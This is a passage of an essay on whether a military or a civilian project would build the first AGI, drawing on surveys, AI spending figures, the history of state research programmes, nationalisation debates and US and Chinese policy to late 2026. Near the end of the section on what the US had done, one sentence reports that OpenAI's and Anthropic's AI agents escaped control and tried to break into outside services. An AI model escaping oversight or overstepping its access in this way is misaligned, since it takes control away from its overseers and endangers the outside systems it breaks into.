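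## What polls, project counts and spending say about a military or civilian origin

The employees in these disputes work for private companies. If a military programme were ahead instead, secrecy laws would bind its staff, and they would have far fewer ways to object in public. Polls at AGI conferences were some of the first attempts to judge how likely or dangerous a military lead would be.

### Two early polls

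*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports the answers of 21 people who attended AGI-09, a conference in Washington in March 2009. They considered the first AI able to pass the Turing test by conversing well enough to pass as human. They gave separate probabilities of a bad outcome for humanity if that AI came from an open-source project, the US military or a for-profit company.

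Four of the 21 respondents put the risk above 60% whoever built AGI. Four gave the same figure for all three developers, and the rest thought the developer mattered but disagreed about which was most dangerous. They were judging danger, so their answers don't show who they expected to build AGI first. Eleven of the 21 worked or studied at universities, and none of the jobs on the published list was in the armed forces. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* adds that people who go to such a conference are probably unusually optimistic about how soon AGI will arrive.

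Most participants also doubted that an extra $100 billion a year would speed up the work much. Many thought AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few capable researchers. Several preferred modest grants for many groups over one crash programme like the Manhattan Project. If they had been right, money would not give a company or an army much of an advantage. The high cost of today's leading models is evidence against their view.

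For *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), Sandberg and Bostrom asked participants at an Oxford conference in January 2011 how likely each type of organisation was to come first. The options included industry, academia, "military/government", small independent groups and open-source projects. They got 35 forms back, a response rate of about 41%. Participants gave the highest probabilities to industry, academia and the military or government, with no statistically significant difference between the three.

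That doesn't mean the participants thought the three equally likely. Suppose that individual answers for each type typically varied by 20 percentage points around the average. Treating the answers as independent, the standard error of the difference between two averages is

20 × √(2/35) ≈ 4.8 percentage points

A gap would have to be about twice that, or more than nine points, to be statistically significant. The participants could have favoured industry over the military by eight points without the poll detecting it.

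One participant said that military AI draws on industry and academia. Sandberg and Bostrom write that the state would presumably soon take control of any breakthrough of strategic interest. In that case, a company could make the discovery and a government could run the project that exploits it.

Sandberg and Bostrom warn readers not to rely much on their informal poll of a self-selected group. Polls this small can show that people who had thought about the subject took a military origin seriously and hadn't reached agreement, but not how probable such an origin is.

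### Counting the projects

Another approach is to list existing projects. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) did this in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank. They searched academic papers, company databases, websites and GitHub, and found 72 active projects in 37 countries.

The institute's first count, in 2017, found 45 projects in 30 countries. But when the researchers applied their better search methods to 2017, they found 70, so only two of the 27 extra projects in the 2020 count represent growth.

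About half of the 72 projects belonged to private companies, and almost half were in the United States. Five were in China. Nine had military connections, but the definition was broad enough to include a small research grant, even for work unrelated to AGI. The nine included Soar and Sigma, two long-running American university projects that try to reproduce the overall structure of human thought. Most of the military connections involved basic research, and a few involved battlefield uses. The researchers found no large government project and concluded that no government was aggressively pursuing AGI for strategic advantage at the time.

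The count relied on public sources, mostly in English, and included only projects that had shown some public activity in the previous three years, so it could not include a completely secret programme. The recount for 2017 is a weak check on this, because it could include projects that were hidden in 2017 but had since become public. It found 25 more projects but no large state effort. It would still have missed a programme that stayed secret for longer than three years.

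The omission of many deep learning groups may matter more. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, is the method behind all the leading models of 2026. So many groups used it in 2020 that Fitzgerald and colleagues included only those that explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. OpenAI and DeepMind qualified, and were among the four largest projects. The other two, both in Lausanne, Switzerland, tried to simulate the brain, and neither is a contender now. Because the largest projects had more than 100 times the staff of the smallest, the count of nine projects out of 72 does not imply a one-in-eight chance of a military origin.

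More recent figures count models instead of projects. According to the United Nations University, companies produced over 90% of the notable AI models of 2025. Quartz, using the same Stanford data, reports 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China. Academia now produces very few notable models, though the Oxford participants had rated it about as highly as industry. These totals cover only publicly known models, so they would miss a military model, but they would also miss the unreleased systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use for their own research.

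### What companies and the Pentagon spend

Spending on the scale that AI now requires is harder to hide than a model. Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their most recent quarter, or about $2.5 billion a day, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that the four companies other than Oracle expect to spend more than $720 billion in 2026, nearly three times as much as two years earlier. Most of this money goes to AI, though some pays for other things, such as Amazon's warehouses.

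American military spending on AI is harder to isolate because the budget combines it with drones. For the 2026 financial year, the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for "AI and autonomy", according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025). About $11.8 billion of that was for drones that fly, sail or travel underwater, which left under $1.6 billion for everything else.

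The request for the 2027 financial year, which began in October 2026, is much larger. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) asks for $46 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", mainly computing equipment that the government would own. Government departments now buy separate groups of chips as they need them, which the Pentagon calls inefficient and too expensive. The money would pay for regional computing centres inside and outside the United States, portable units for troops in the field and a "strategic training core".

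The training core is the item that matters most for where the Singularity would begin, because a military that only runs models depends on the companies that make them, while one that can train large models could in principle start an intelligence explosion itself. The overview doesn't specify how much of the money would go to training or what kind of models the Pentagon would train.

A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs roughly $35 billion to $60 billion, including chips, according to common industry estimates. If the Pentagon spent the whole $46 billion on one site, it could build one about as large as Amazon's in New Carlisle. But it plans to divide the money among many sites and some private contractors, so its largest site would be much smaller.

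The programme may not get the money. It had no funding in 2025 or 2026, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*. The whole $46 billion is part of a $350 billion package that the administration wants to pass through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The House has approved a framework with just $60 billion for defence, and Democrats take control of Congress in January, as Mesa (2026) reports in *Trump pushes $350B military bill*. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said in November that the $350 billion bill is "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

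Senators have proposed moving nearly $69 billion of the package into the ordinary defence budget. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* lists missile defence, drones and munitions among the priorities, but not AI infrastructure. The United States has been at war with Iran and is short of missiles, so computing centres face strong competition for money.

Congress has approved far less money for state-built models. A law of July 2025 gave the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, $150 million to develop AI models, according to MeriTalk's *Reconciliation Package Pours Billions Into AI, Cyber Programs*. The law mentions "self-improving" models for use in science and engineering. The sum is less than a third of Infobae's lowest estimate for the cost of training GPT-6 Astra.

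### What is known about Chinese spending

The gap between private and state investment in AI is smaller in China, though the data are poor. Private investors put $12.4 billion into Chinese AI in 2025, against $285.9 billion in the United States, according to Quartz. Chinese government investment funds have put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies since 2000, or about $7 billion a year on average. But this state investment in private companies doesn't establish that the state directs their research.

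Private investment figures also leave out what large companies spend from their own income. In February 2025, Alibaba announced a plan to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years.

The best-known estimate of the Chinese military's AI spending dates back to 2021, when Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University examined 343 AI-related contracts that the People's Liberation Army had published in 2020. They estimated that it spent at least $1.6 billion a year on AI. Most of the contracts were for uses such as drones, intelligence analysis and maintenance. Their data would not have included secret contracts.

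The table compares these sums with the five American companies' spending of $2.5 billion a day.

| Spending | Amount | Time the five companies need to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| US Energy Department's AI models, approved in 2025 | $0.15 billion | Under an hour and a half |
| Chinese military AI, estimate for 2020 | $1.6 billion a year | 15 hours |
| Pentagon's request for AI and autonomy, 2026 | $13.4 billion | 5 days |
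| Pentagon's request for its own AI infrastructure, 2027 | $46 billion | 18 days |
| Alibaba's three-year plan | $53 billion | 3 weeks |

A secret programme could be larger than anything in the table, but government budgets limit how large. The United States spends around $100 billion a year on all its intelligence agencies, civilian and military. Even if the government diverted all of that to AI, it would be about a seventh of what the four largest spenders plan to spend in 2026. China's entire official defence budget for 2025, about $250 billion, would be about a third of that planned spending.

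These comparisons make it very unlikely that either military is secretly matching the whole American industry, but they don't rule out a single competitive project. The companies spend most of their money on serving customers and on capacity for future growth, while Astra's training run cost at most about $1 billion by Infobae's estimate. The Pentagon's 2027 request includes $2.4 billion for a classified programme called "AI-Enabled Deterrence", which could pay for at least two such runs if that were its purpose. To have a leading project, the military would also need researchers, many preliminary experiments and a place in the queue for chips.

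### DARPA's part in earlier AI research

The American military once had a much larger role. Its research agency, founded as ARPA in 1958 and now called DARPA, became the main funder of American AI research in the 1960s, when hardly anyone could sell the results. It supported large groups at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon and at first let them choose most of their own research. After 1969, Congress required military-funded research to relate more clearly to military needs. Fitzgerald and colleagues found that many of the academic AGI projects of 2020 still had funding from DARPA or similar agencies.

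DARPA came closest to a state project for machine intelligence with its Strategic Computing Initiative, which ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost about $1 billion. Japan had recently begun its Fifth Generation programme, a government plan for a new kind of intelligent computer, and American officials feared falling behind. DARPA wanted to develop chips, computer designs and AI software together and demonstrate them in three military applications: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force fighter pilots and a system to help Navy commanders manage a battle.

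The self-driving vehicle could follow a road slowly, but it had trouble with shadows and changing light. The reasoning systems worked in narrow areas and failed outside them. In the late 1980s DARPA shifted the programme towards faster computers, where progress was easier. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, who wrote a history of the initiative, conclude that it never produced the promised machine intelligence, though it advanced several of its components. Japan's programme disappointed too, and some AGI-09 participants cited it as a reason to distrust large projects built around one idea.

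That history is weaker evidence against a state project now, because DARPA was trying to produce abilities that nobody knew how to build. A government that started today would copy methods that already work, and its main problems would be getting chips and staff.

DARPA's later successes mostly ended up in companies. Apple's assistant Siri grew out of a DARPA programme at the research institute SRI. The agency's races for driverless cars, which began in 2004, trained many of the people who later built Google's driverless cars. Military money helped to start this work, as it had with Silicon Valley's early chips, but the military did not keep ownership of it.

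Adjusted for inflation, the Strategic Computing Initiative cost a little more over ten years than the five companies now spend in a day. DARPA's whole annual budget, a little over $4 billion, would cover less than two days of their spending. AI researchers who wanted a large computer in the 1960s often needed the Pentagon, but in 2026 it is the Pentagon that comes to the companies.

The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, testified to a Senate subcommittee in May 2026. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, he complained that China was copying models from American laboratories that are spending hundreds of billions of dollars. He put the American lead at six to 12 months and attributed it to chips, power, innovation and investment. His account fits the budget figures, though an official who knew of a better military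 system might not disclose it.

### Forecasts and trust

Prediction markets add little on this question. Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, has offered bets on which company will have the best AI model at the end of a given month, and has settled them by Arena scores. A military laboratory wouldn't enter its model in Arena, so these bets exclude it. A bet on whether a military would build AGI first would also be hard to settle, because whoever built it first could keep it secret. The prices are useful for comparing companies over the next few weeks.

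Surveys of trust instead measure whom people would like in charge. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, surveyed 2,000 American adults. Of these, 50% had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI in the public interest, compared with 49% for the US military and 44% for technology companies as a group. Facebook came last among all the organisations on the list.

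AI researchers answered differently in 2019, when Zhang, Dafoe and several colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at two leading AI conferences. The respondents had a good deal of trust in international and scientific organisations, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and little trust in national militaries, Chinese technology companies or Facebook.

Both surveys came before ChatGPT, and the public has since had more experience of the companies. In 2024 the Pew Research Center found that 59% of American adults and 55% of the AI experts it surveyed had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Similar shares, 62% of the public and 53% of the experts, had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Pew's questions differ from the earlier ones, so the results can't be compared to measure how far trust has fallen.

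AI researchers' distrust of the military may have more practical effect than the public's confidence in it, because a state project would have to hire these researchers or compel them to work, at least until AI can do the research. In the 2019 survey, they overwhelmingly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons but were much less opposed to work on military logistics. A government would therefore find it easier to recruit them for a project it presented as defence or science than for one it presented as a weapon.

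## How a government could take over or build the leading project

A government that wants the leading AI project can build one from nothing, nationalise a company, steer a company through contracts and legal orders, or merge several companies into one state-backed project. The table lists what the state would have to supply in each case.

| Route | Money | Chips | Staff | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
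| Build from nothing | The whole cost, years before any result | New sites, and a place near the front of the queue for chips | Hundreds of experts, mostly from the companies | A budget from the legislature |
| Nationalise a company | Compensation for the owners | New leases for any chips the company rents | Terms that persuade the existing staff to stay | A law that lets the state take the company |
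| Steer by contract and order | The price of the contracts | None, unless the contract promises some | A few officials who understand the work | Procurement and emergency laws |
| Merge the companies | Compensation or new investment | None at first, since the companies pool theirs | One chain of command for rival teams | An exemption from competition law, and orders for companies that refuse |

### Where each route could fail

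If a government started from nothing and took two years to match today's largest site, the largest site by then would be nearly 11 times the size of the government's, at the present rate of one doubling every seven months. The government would also need methods that the companies keep secret, so it would have to hire people who know them. Ordinary federal salaries stop at around $200,000 a year, a small fraction of what the companies pay their best researchers, though an outside contractor could pay more.

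Nationalisation would give the state a working project immediately, but an American president probably can't do it alone. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he couldn't do so without Congress. The Constitution also requires fair compensation, which could be very large. In June 2026 there was talk of trillion-dollar stock market valuations for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to InternetUA's *Якщо “бульбашка” ШІ лусне* (2026). The state would get few chips for that money, because both companies rent nearly all of theirs. Staff could also quit, as most of OpenAI's threatened to do in 2023.

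A state can also run a company without buying it. Woodrow Wilson's government took control of the American railways in December 1917, guaranteed their owners an income, and returned the lines in 1920.

The main American law for steering companies is the Defense Production Act of 1950. It lets the president make a company accept government orders for national defence and fill them before its other work, direct scarce materials to priority uses, and demand information. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make AI companies report their largest training runs, but President Trump cancelled that order in 2025. Congress wrote the act with goods such as steel and aircraft parts in mind. It could plausibly make Nvidia fill a government order first, but it is much less clear that it could force a company to train a model in a way the company rejects.

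The same act can protect companies from competition law when they cooperate under an agreement that the government approves, which would help with a merger. The gain in computing power could be large. By Epoch AI's estimates, the five biggest American developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents between them at the end of 2025, and OpenAI's research used about 0.85 million. If a merged project gave half of the total to research, it would have

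3.05 / 0.85 ≈ 3.6

times as much research compute as OpenAI had. A company whose compute grows 2.5-fold a year would need about 17 months to get there alone.

But the companies use different chips and write their software to suit them. Google, for example, designs its own processors. A merged project could easily spend some of those 17 months making its machines work together and deciding which team's design to train. The companies' leaders are also rivals, and some of them have fallen out badly.

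### The Manhattan Project comparison

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945, or roughly $35 billion in today's money, and employed around 130,000 people at its peak. More than 80% of the money went to the factories at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium, and Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium. The physicists' laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, the best-known part of the project, took only about 4%.

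Private companies did much of the work on the Manhattan Project. DuPont built and ran Hanford, and Union Carbide and a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak ran plants at Oak Ridge. The government owned the plants and everything they made, while the contractors supplied most of the staff. General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in charge, could claim the highest priority for scarce materials, much as a president could now under the Defense Production Act.

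The Manhattan Project had scattered sites and spent enormous sums on industrial plant, so it resembled today's AI industry more than the popular image of a desert laboratory suggests. But the main organisations, the intellectual property and the investment in AI are all private, as Poneman (2024) points out in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*. In 1942 nobody was selling atomic bombs, so the government had no competitors at home and no shareholders to compensate. Today it would be a late entrant to a market where five American companies spend as much every two weeks as the whole Manhattan Project cost.

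The comparison also fails because the American lead in AI is much shorter. The United States had the atomic bomb for just over four years before the first Soviet test, while China's AI companies are only six to eight months behind the American ones.

American leaders started the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first, but this fear was mistaken (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). In June 1942 Hitler decided against an all-out effort, after his advisers estimated that a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. By late 1944 American investigators had learned that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left Los Alamos for that reason, and the project carried on. A government could likewise start an AI project to beat a rival programme that doesn't exist, and then find it very hard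 to stop.

### When a crash programme can work

If the American government had spent 40% of national income on the military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still not have had a bomb by 1935. The basic science was too immature for anyone to know what to spend the money on. John-Clark Levin and Matthijs Maas use this example in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) to ask how anyone could tell when AGI had come within reach of a crash programme.

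Levin and Maas use a scientific problem's "surface area" to mean how easily researchers can divide it into parts and work on them at the same time. If the next step is a single theoretical insight, extra staff hardly help. By 1942 physicists had broken the bomb down into problems such as separating isotopes and shaping explosives, so the Army could make progress by funding work on all of them at once. Levin and Maas call this stage the runway. They thought AI in 2020 probably hadn't reached it, but allowed that enlarging existing models might be enough, or that one final insight might produce AGI without a runway.

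The Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme each took about 0.4% of American national income in their most expensive year. Levin and Maas calculated that this share was around $80 billion in 2020, and it would be roughly $125 billion now. They assumed no private company could afford this. The four largest American spenders together now expect to invest nearly six times as much in 2026, so money alone no longer gives a state an advantage over the companies. It would have to rely on its legal powers and on pooling what the companies own.

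Levin and Maas also inferred from investors' behaviour that AI was not yet on the runway, since no AI laboratory had secured even several billion dollars a year. By that test, many investors now think AI is on the runway, though they could be wrong. Levin and Maas warn that governments may start several crash programmes too early before one succeeds. DARPA's attempt in the 1980s seems to have been one of these.

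Their main worry is that a government might change its mind suddenly. While AGI looks distant, a government gives up little by cooperating internationally. Once its advisers conclude that it could build AGI within a few years with a large enough budget, holding back could mean losing to a rival that reaches the same conclusion. A treaty that had worked well for years could then collapse in a few months, even though the technology had been improving steadily.

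### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known prediction of a state project in "IV. The Project", part of *Situational Awareness*. He expected the mood in Washington to become somber around 2026 or 2027, and some form of government AGI project to be under way by 2027 or 2028. He predicted that a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, the leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power.

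He doesn't think this requires literal nationalisation. He prefers to compare it to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and suggests a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the data centre owners. He notes that Boeing's B-29 bomber cost more to develop than the atomic bomb.

Aschenbrenner's strongest reason for a government project is security. He argues that no private company can keep its models safe if Chinese intelligence makes stealing them its top priority, and that only a state can vet and monitor staff closely enough to protect them. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory, but it also warns that a national project would be hard to set up and secure. Aschenbrenner also wants a proven chain of command, and doesn't think a chief executive should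 have sole control of something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal.

Aschenbrenner expects the government to be slow at first and then to move very quickly. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the bomb in 1939, but Enrico Fermi at first received only $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort did not begin until December 1941. In early 2020, American officials went from playing down Covid to closing much of the country within weeks. For AI, Aschenbrenner thinks the trigger might be proof of Chinese spying or a frightening demonstration, such as an AI system breaking into critical computer systems on its own.

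In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Despite the name, the proposal was mostly a way to steer companies that could all stay in private hands. It called for long-term government contracts for the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's top priority rating for the equipment they need.

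### Why a state project may not follow

Other technologies with great military value never led to a government project like the one Aschenbrenner presents as inevitable. Armies depend on electricity, steel and computers, yet private companies developed and still supply most of them. Governments usually leave the general-purpose parts of a weapon to the open market and keep only the last few steps secret. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the difficult part, making the explosive material, has to stay under state control.

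Whether AI would go the same way depends on how much of its military value is in the model itself. If a model is more like electricity, an army can buy access and add its own secret data and tools, so the government has little reason to take over the supplier. If the model can design weapons or break into networks with little help, anyone who steals it gets most of that value. The second case becomes more likely as AI systems need less support from people, so the electricity comparison is probably weakest during an intelligence explosion.

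A government could also act too late to gain a monopoly. If several companies had AI that could do research, and open-weight versions followed a few months behind, seizing one company would not be enough. The government would also have to control most of the world's advanced chips.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, accepts the nuclear comparison in one respect. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of AI companies can decide almost alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. But the harm from a model comes later, through what other people do with it, and releasing a general, improvable capability to the public has no nuclear parallel. She concludes that the US government needs space and time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI, and a programme designed for racing would give it less of both.

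### What the United States had done by December 2026

The Genesis Mission is the federal programme that officials most often compare to the Manhattan Project. Trump ordered it in November 2025, directing the Energy Department to connect the supercomputers and scientific data of its national laboratories and to build AI models and agents that speed up research in fields such as fusion, materials and medicine. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies have agreed to take part. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post argues that the comparison gets the ownership backwards, since America has gone "from a sovereign owner to a mere tenant" of the technology companies. This criticism seems fair, because the companies have much more computing power than the national laboratories.

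The clearest test of the state's power over a leading company was a contract dispute with Anthropic. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company let the armed forces use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply, or to declare it a "supply chain risk", which would bar it from military work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Claude was essential and the other that it was dangerous.

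The administration chose to exclude Anthropic. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon applied the label. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related designation. The government never carried out its threat to use the act, so no court has decided whether the act can compel a company to change its model.

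OpenAI agreed its own terms with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. When several companies have similar models, a government can steer them fairly easily because it can replace one that refuses. If one company were far ahead, its refusal would matter much more, and the government would be much more tempted to compel it.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth are members. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

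Trump gave the Super Intelligence Force the job of "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" to keep America ahead, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. His announcement did not indicate what authority it would have, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The Force has told AI laboratories to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). But Hindustan Times reports that its charter only proposes examining whether they should be legally required to.

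The Force has 120 days to deliver a report on the risks of AI and the government's role. The report is due on 1 February 2027 if the 120 days began with the announcement, or around mid-February if they began with the Force's first work in mid-October. On 3 December its members met the six companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord and set dates for some of its controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

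The Justice Department has a Super Intelligence Task Force too, but National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its work as coordinating investigations and prosecutions.

These names can mislead. On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Under Marine Corps guidance, the new term covers the same technologies as the legal definition of AI, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The term could therefore include a spreadsheet assistant in a government office.

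The Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November. Its head, Cameron Stanley, said it would "harness the full power of sovereign Super Intelligence". But its existing programmes and partnerships continue unchanged, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). They include the Maven Smart System, which helps commanders analyse intelligence and find targets. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that Trump's order doesn't require changes to existing contracts or regulations. Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026) reports that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate.

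The Force writes recommendations, the Pentagon office distributes tools, and the Genesis Mission applies AI to science. None of these is a state project to build superintelligence in the older sense of the word. The "strategic training core" in the Pentagon's 2027 budget request comes closest, but Congress may not fund it.

One of the triggers in Aschenbrenner's forecast has already occurred without the result he expected, though the forecast runs to 2028, so it hasn't failed. InternetUA reports that House Democrats demanded explanations from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic after the companies' AI agents escaped control and tried to break into outside services. The administration responded with a task force and a voluntary accord, and Trump has ruled out federal regulation. A more damaging incident might still change his mind or a later president's.

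### The argument over nationalisation

The best-known American supporters of nationalisation have different worries. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that a few very rich men shouldn't control. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders would wait to see whether OpenAI and Anthropic can make money. If they can't, the two argue in a Guardian article that InternetUA summarises, the laboratories would still be valuable to society, and the state could develop AI as a public good. They think the companies are vulnerable because each expensive model earns good money for only a few months, and Chinese open-weight models may follow soon after.

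A failing company might cost the state little more than the company's debts. A company on the edge of an intelligence explosion could cost more than a trillion dollars, and its owners would fight the sale in court while the research continued. A government that wants to control an intelligence explosion but waits for a low price would therefore act only if the explosion looked unlikely.

Adam Thierer opposes state ownership and far-reaching state control of AI in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He points out that people have called for similar measures, for similar reasons, in every major technological revolution. That history is a good reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it can't show whether AI is an exception.

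Alex Karp, who runs the military software company Palantir, suspects the AI companies of wanting state involvement for their own benefit. In Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026), he argues that state involvement would shift their legal liabilities, for example over copyright, to the public and secure their finances. Karp has a commercial interest here, because Palantir makes its money by selling governments and companies software that can use anyone's models. Il Foglio notes that neither Amodei nor Altman has proposed nationalisation. In Italy, the Five Star Movement wants "state-run artificial intelligence".

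Partial ownership is a more likely step. In August 2025 the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in return for subsidies it had already promised the company. It also holds a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which gives it a veto over certain decisions without a large investment. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) attacks Republicans for supporting such stakes after years of accusing Democrats of socialism. A golden share in an AI company could let a president block a release or a move abroad, but it would not let him choose what the company's researchers work on.

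### State control in China

China's government has more ways to steer a company and faces weaker courts. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba, two days before what would have been the largest share sale in history. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had just criticised the regulators in a speech. In 2021 a state-backed investor took a 1% stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and one of its three board seats. Many private companies also have Communist Party committees.

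China's stated goals for AI are broad. Under a 2017 plan, it aims to become the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on adoption, with targets of more than 70% for AI agents and devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. China announced no crash programme for superintelligence in either plan, although a government might well keep one secret.

Under a policy called military–civil fusion, China's armed forces draw on universities and private companies for research, and a 2017 law requires every organisation to support state intelligence work. Chinese military purchasing documents have mentioned DeepSeek's models, but this suggests only that the army is a likely customer.

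State-backed institutes have tried to build leading models themselves. In 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence presented Wu Dao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence openly pursues AGI by a different method, meant to learn from little data, and in 2024 it showed a simulated child called Tong Tong. Neither institute leads today. Tang Jie, who directed the Wu Dao project, also helped found Zhipu, a company that now benefits from part of the academy's experience.

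State pressure can also set a project back. According to the Financial Times, officials encouraged DeepSeek to train a new model on Huawei's chips in 2025, but technical problems delayed the release and forced the company to return to Nvidia's chips for training. Some DeepSeek employees also reportedly had to hand in their passports. This makes leaks and departures less likely but may put off researchers who could work abroad.

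A merger would change China's position more than America's. ChinaTalk's middle estimate of the computing power available to Chinese users is 2.8 million H100-equivalents. That is less than half of what the five American developers used at the end of 2025, but about 1.6 times what OpenAI used. If Beijing could pool all of it while the American companies stayed separate, China might have the world's largest single project. But Beijing could pool only part of it, because some of the chips are abroad and others run services that businesses rely on.

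### The development zone in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how the next few years might go, describes such a merger. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published it in April 2025, and its account of Chinese policy is invention based on their judgement. In the story, China's leaders conclude in 2026 that they are falling behind because they have too few chips and have spread them among too many companies. They bring the best researchers into a collective led by a fictional company, DeepCent, and build a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power station on the east coast. The researchers gradually move to the zone, and most of the country's new AI chips go there.

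In the story, the zone lets the government put scarce chips to work on one programme and makes theft and sabotage harder. Chinese spies steal the leading American model early in 2027. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, but they do little damage because the zone has cut its outside connections. In reality, Zhipu, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek were still separate companies with competing models in late 2026.

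The American government in the scenario is more cautious. After the theft, some of the president's advisers want to nationalise the leading company, OpenBrain, but others fear that this would slow it down. The president instead adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team, and a committee of officials and company leaders later oversees the project. In one of the two endings, he uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the rival American projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%, but the state does not take ownership of the company.

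## Whether the first breakthrough could be kept secret

In *AI 2027*, the president can intervene because officials already work inside OpenBrain and know what it has built. A real government might find out much later. AI companies use their best models internally, sometimes for months, before releasing them, so a company could start an intelligence explosion without announcing anything. A state could also run a covert project, but it would have to hide the chips, buildings and people from other states.

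### Models that only the company uses

Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026. It had released none of them by 5 November, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. By then Anthropic had had the oldest of the three for more than three months. METR knew about the models before the public did because it had spent 11 weeks studying the company's research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

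Staff who used the best of these models said it made them about 12 times as productive, on average. Overall progress sped up much less. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this, and thinks AI probably accounts for most of the present acceleration.

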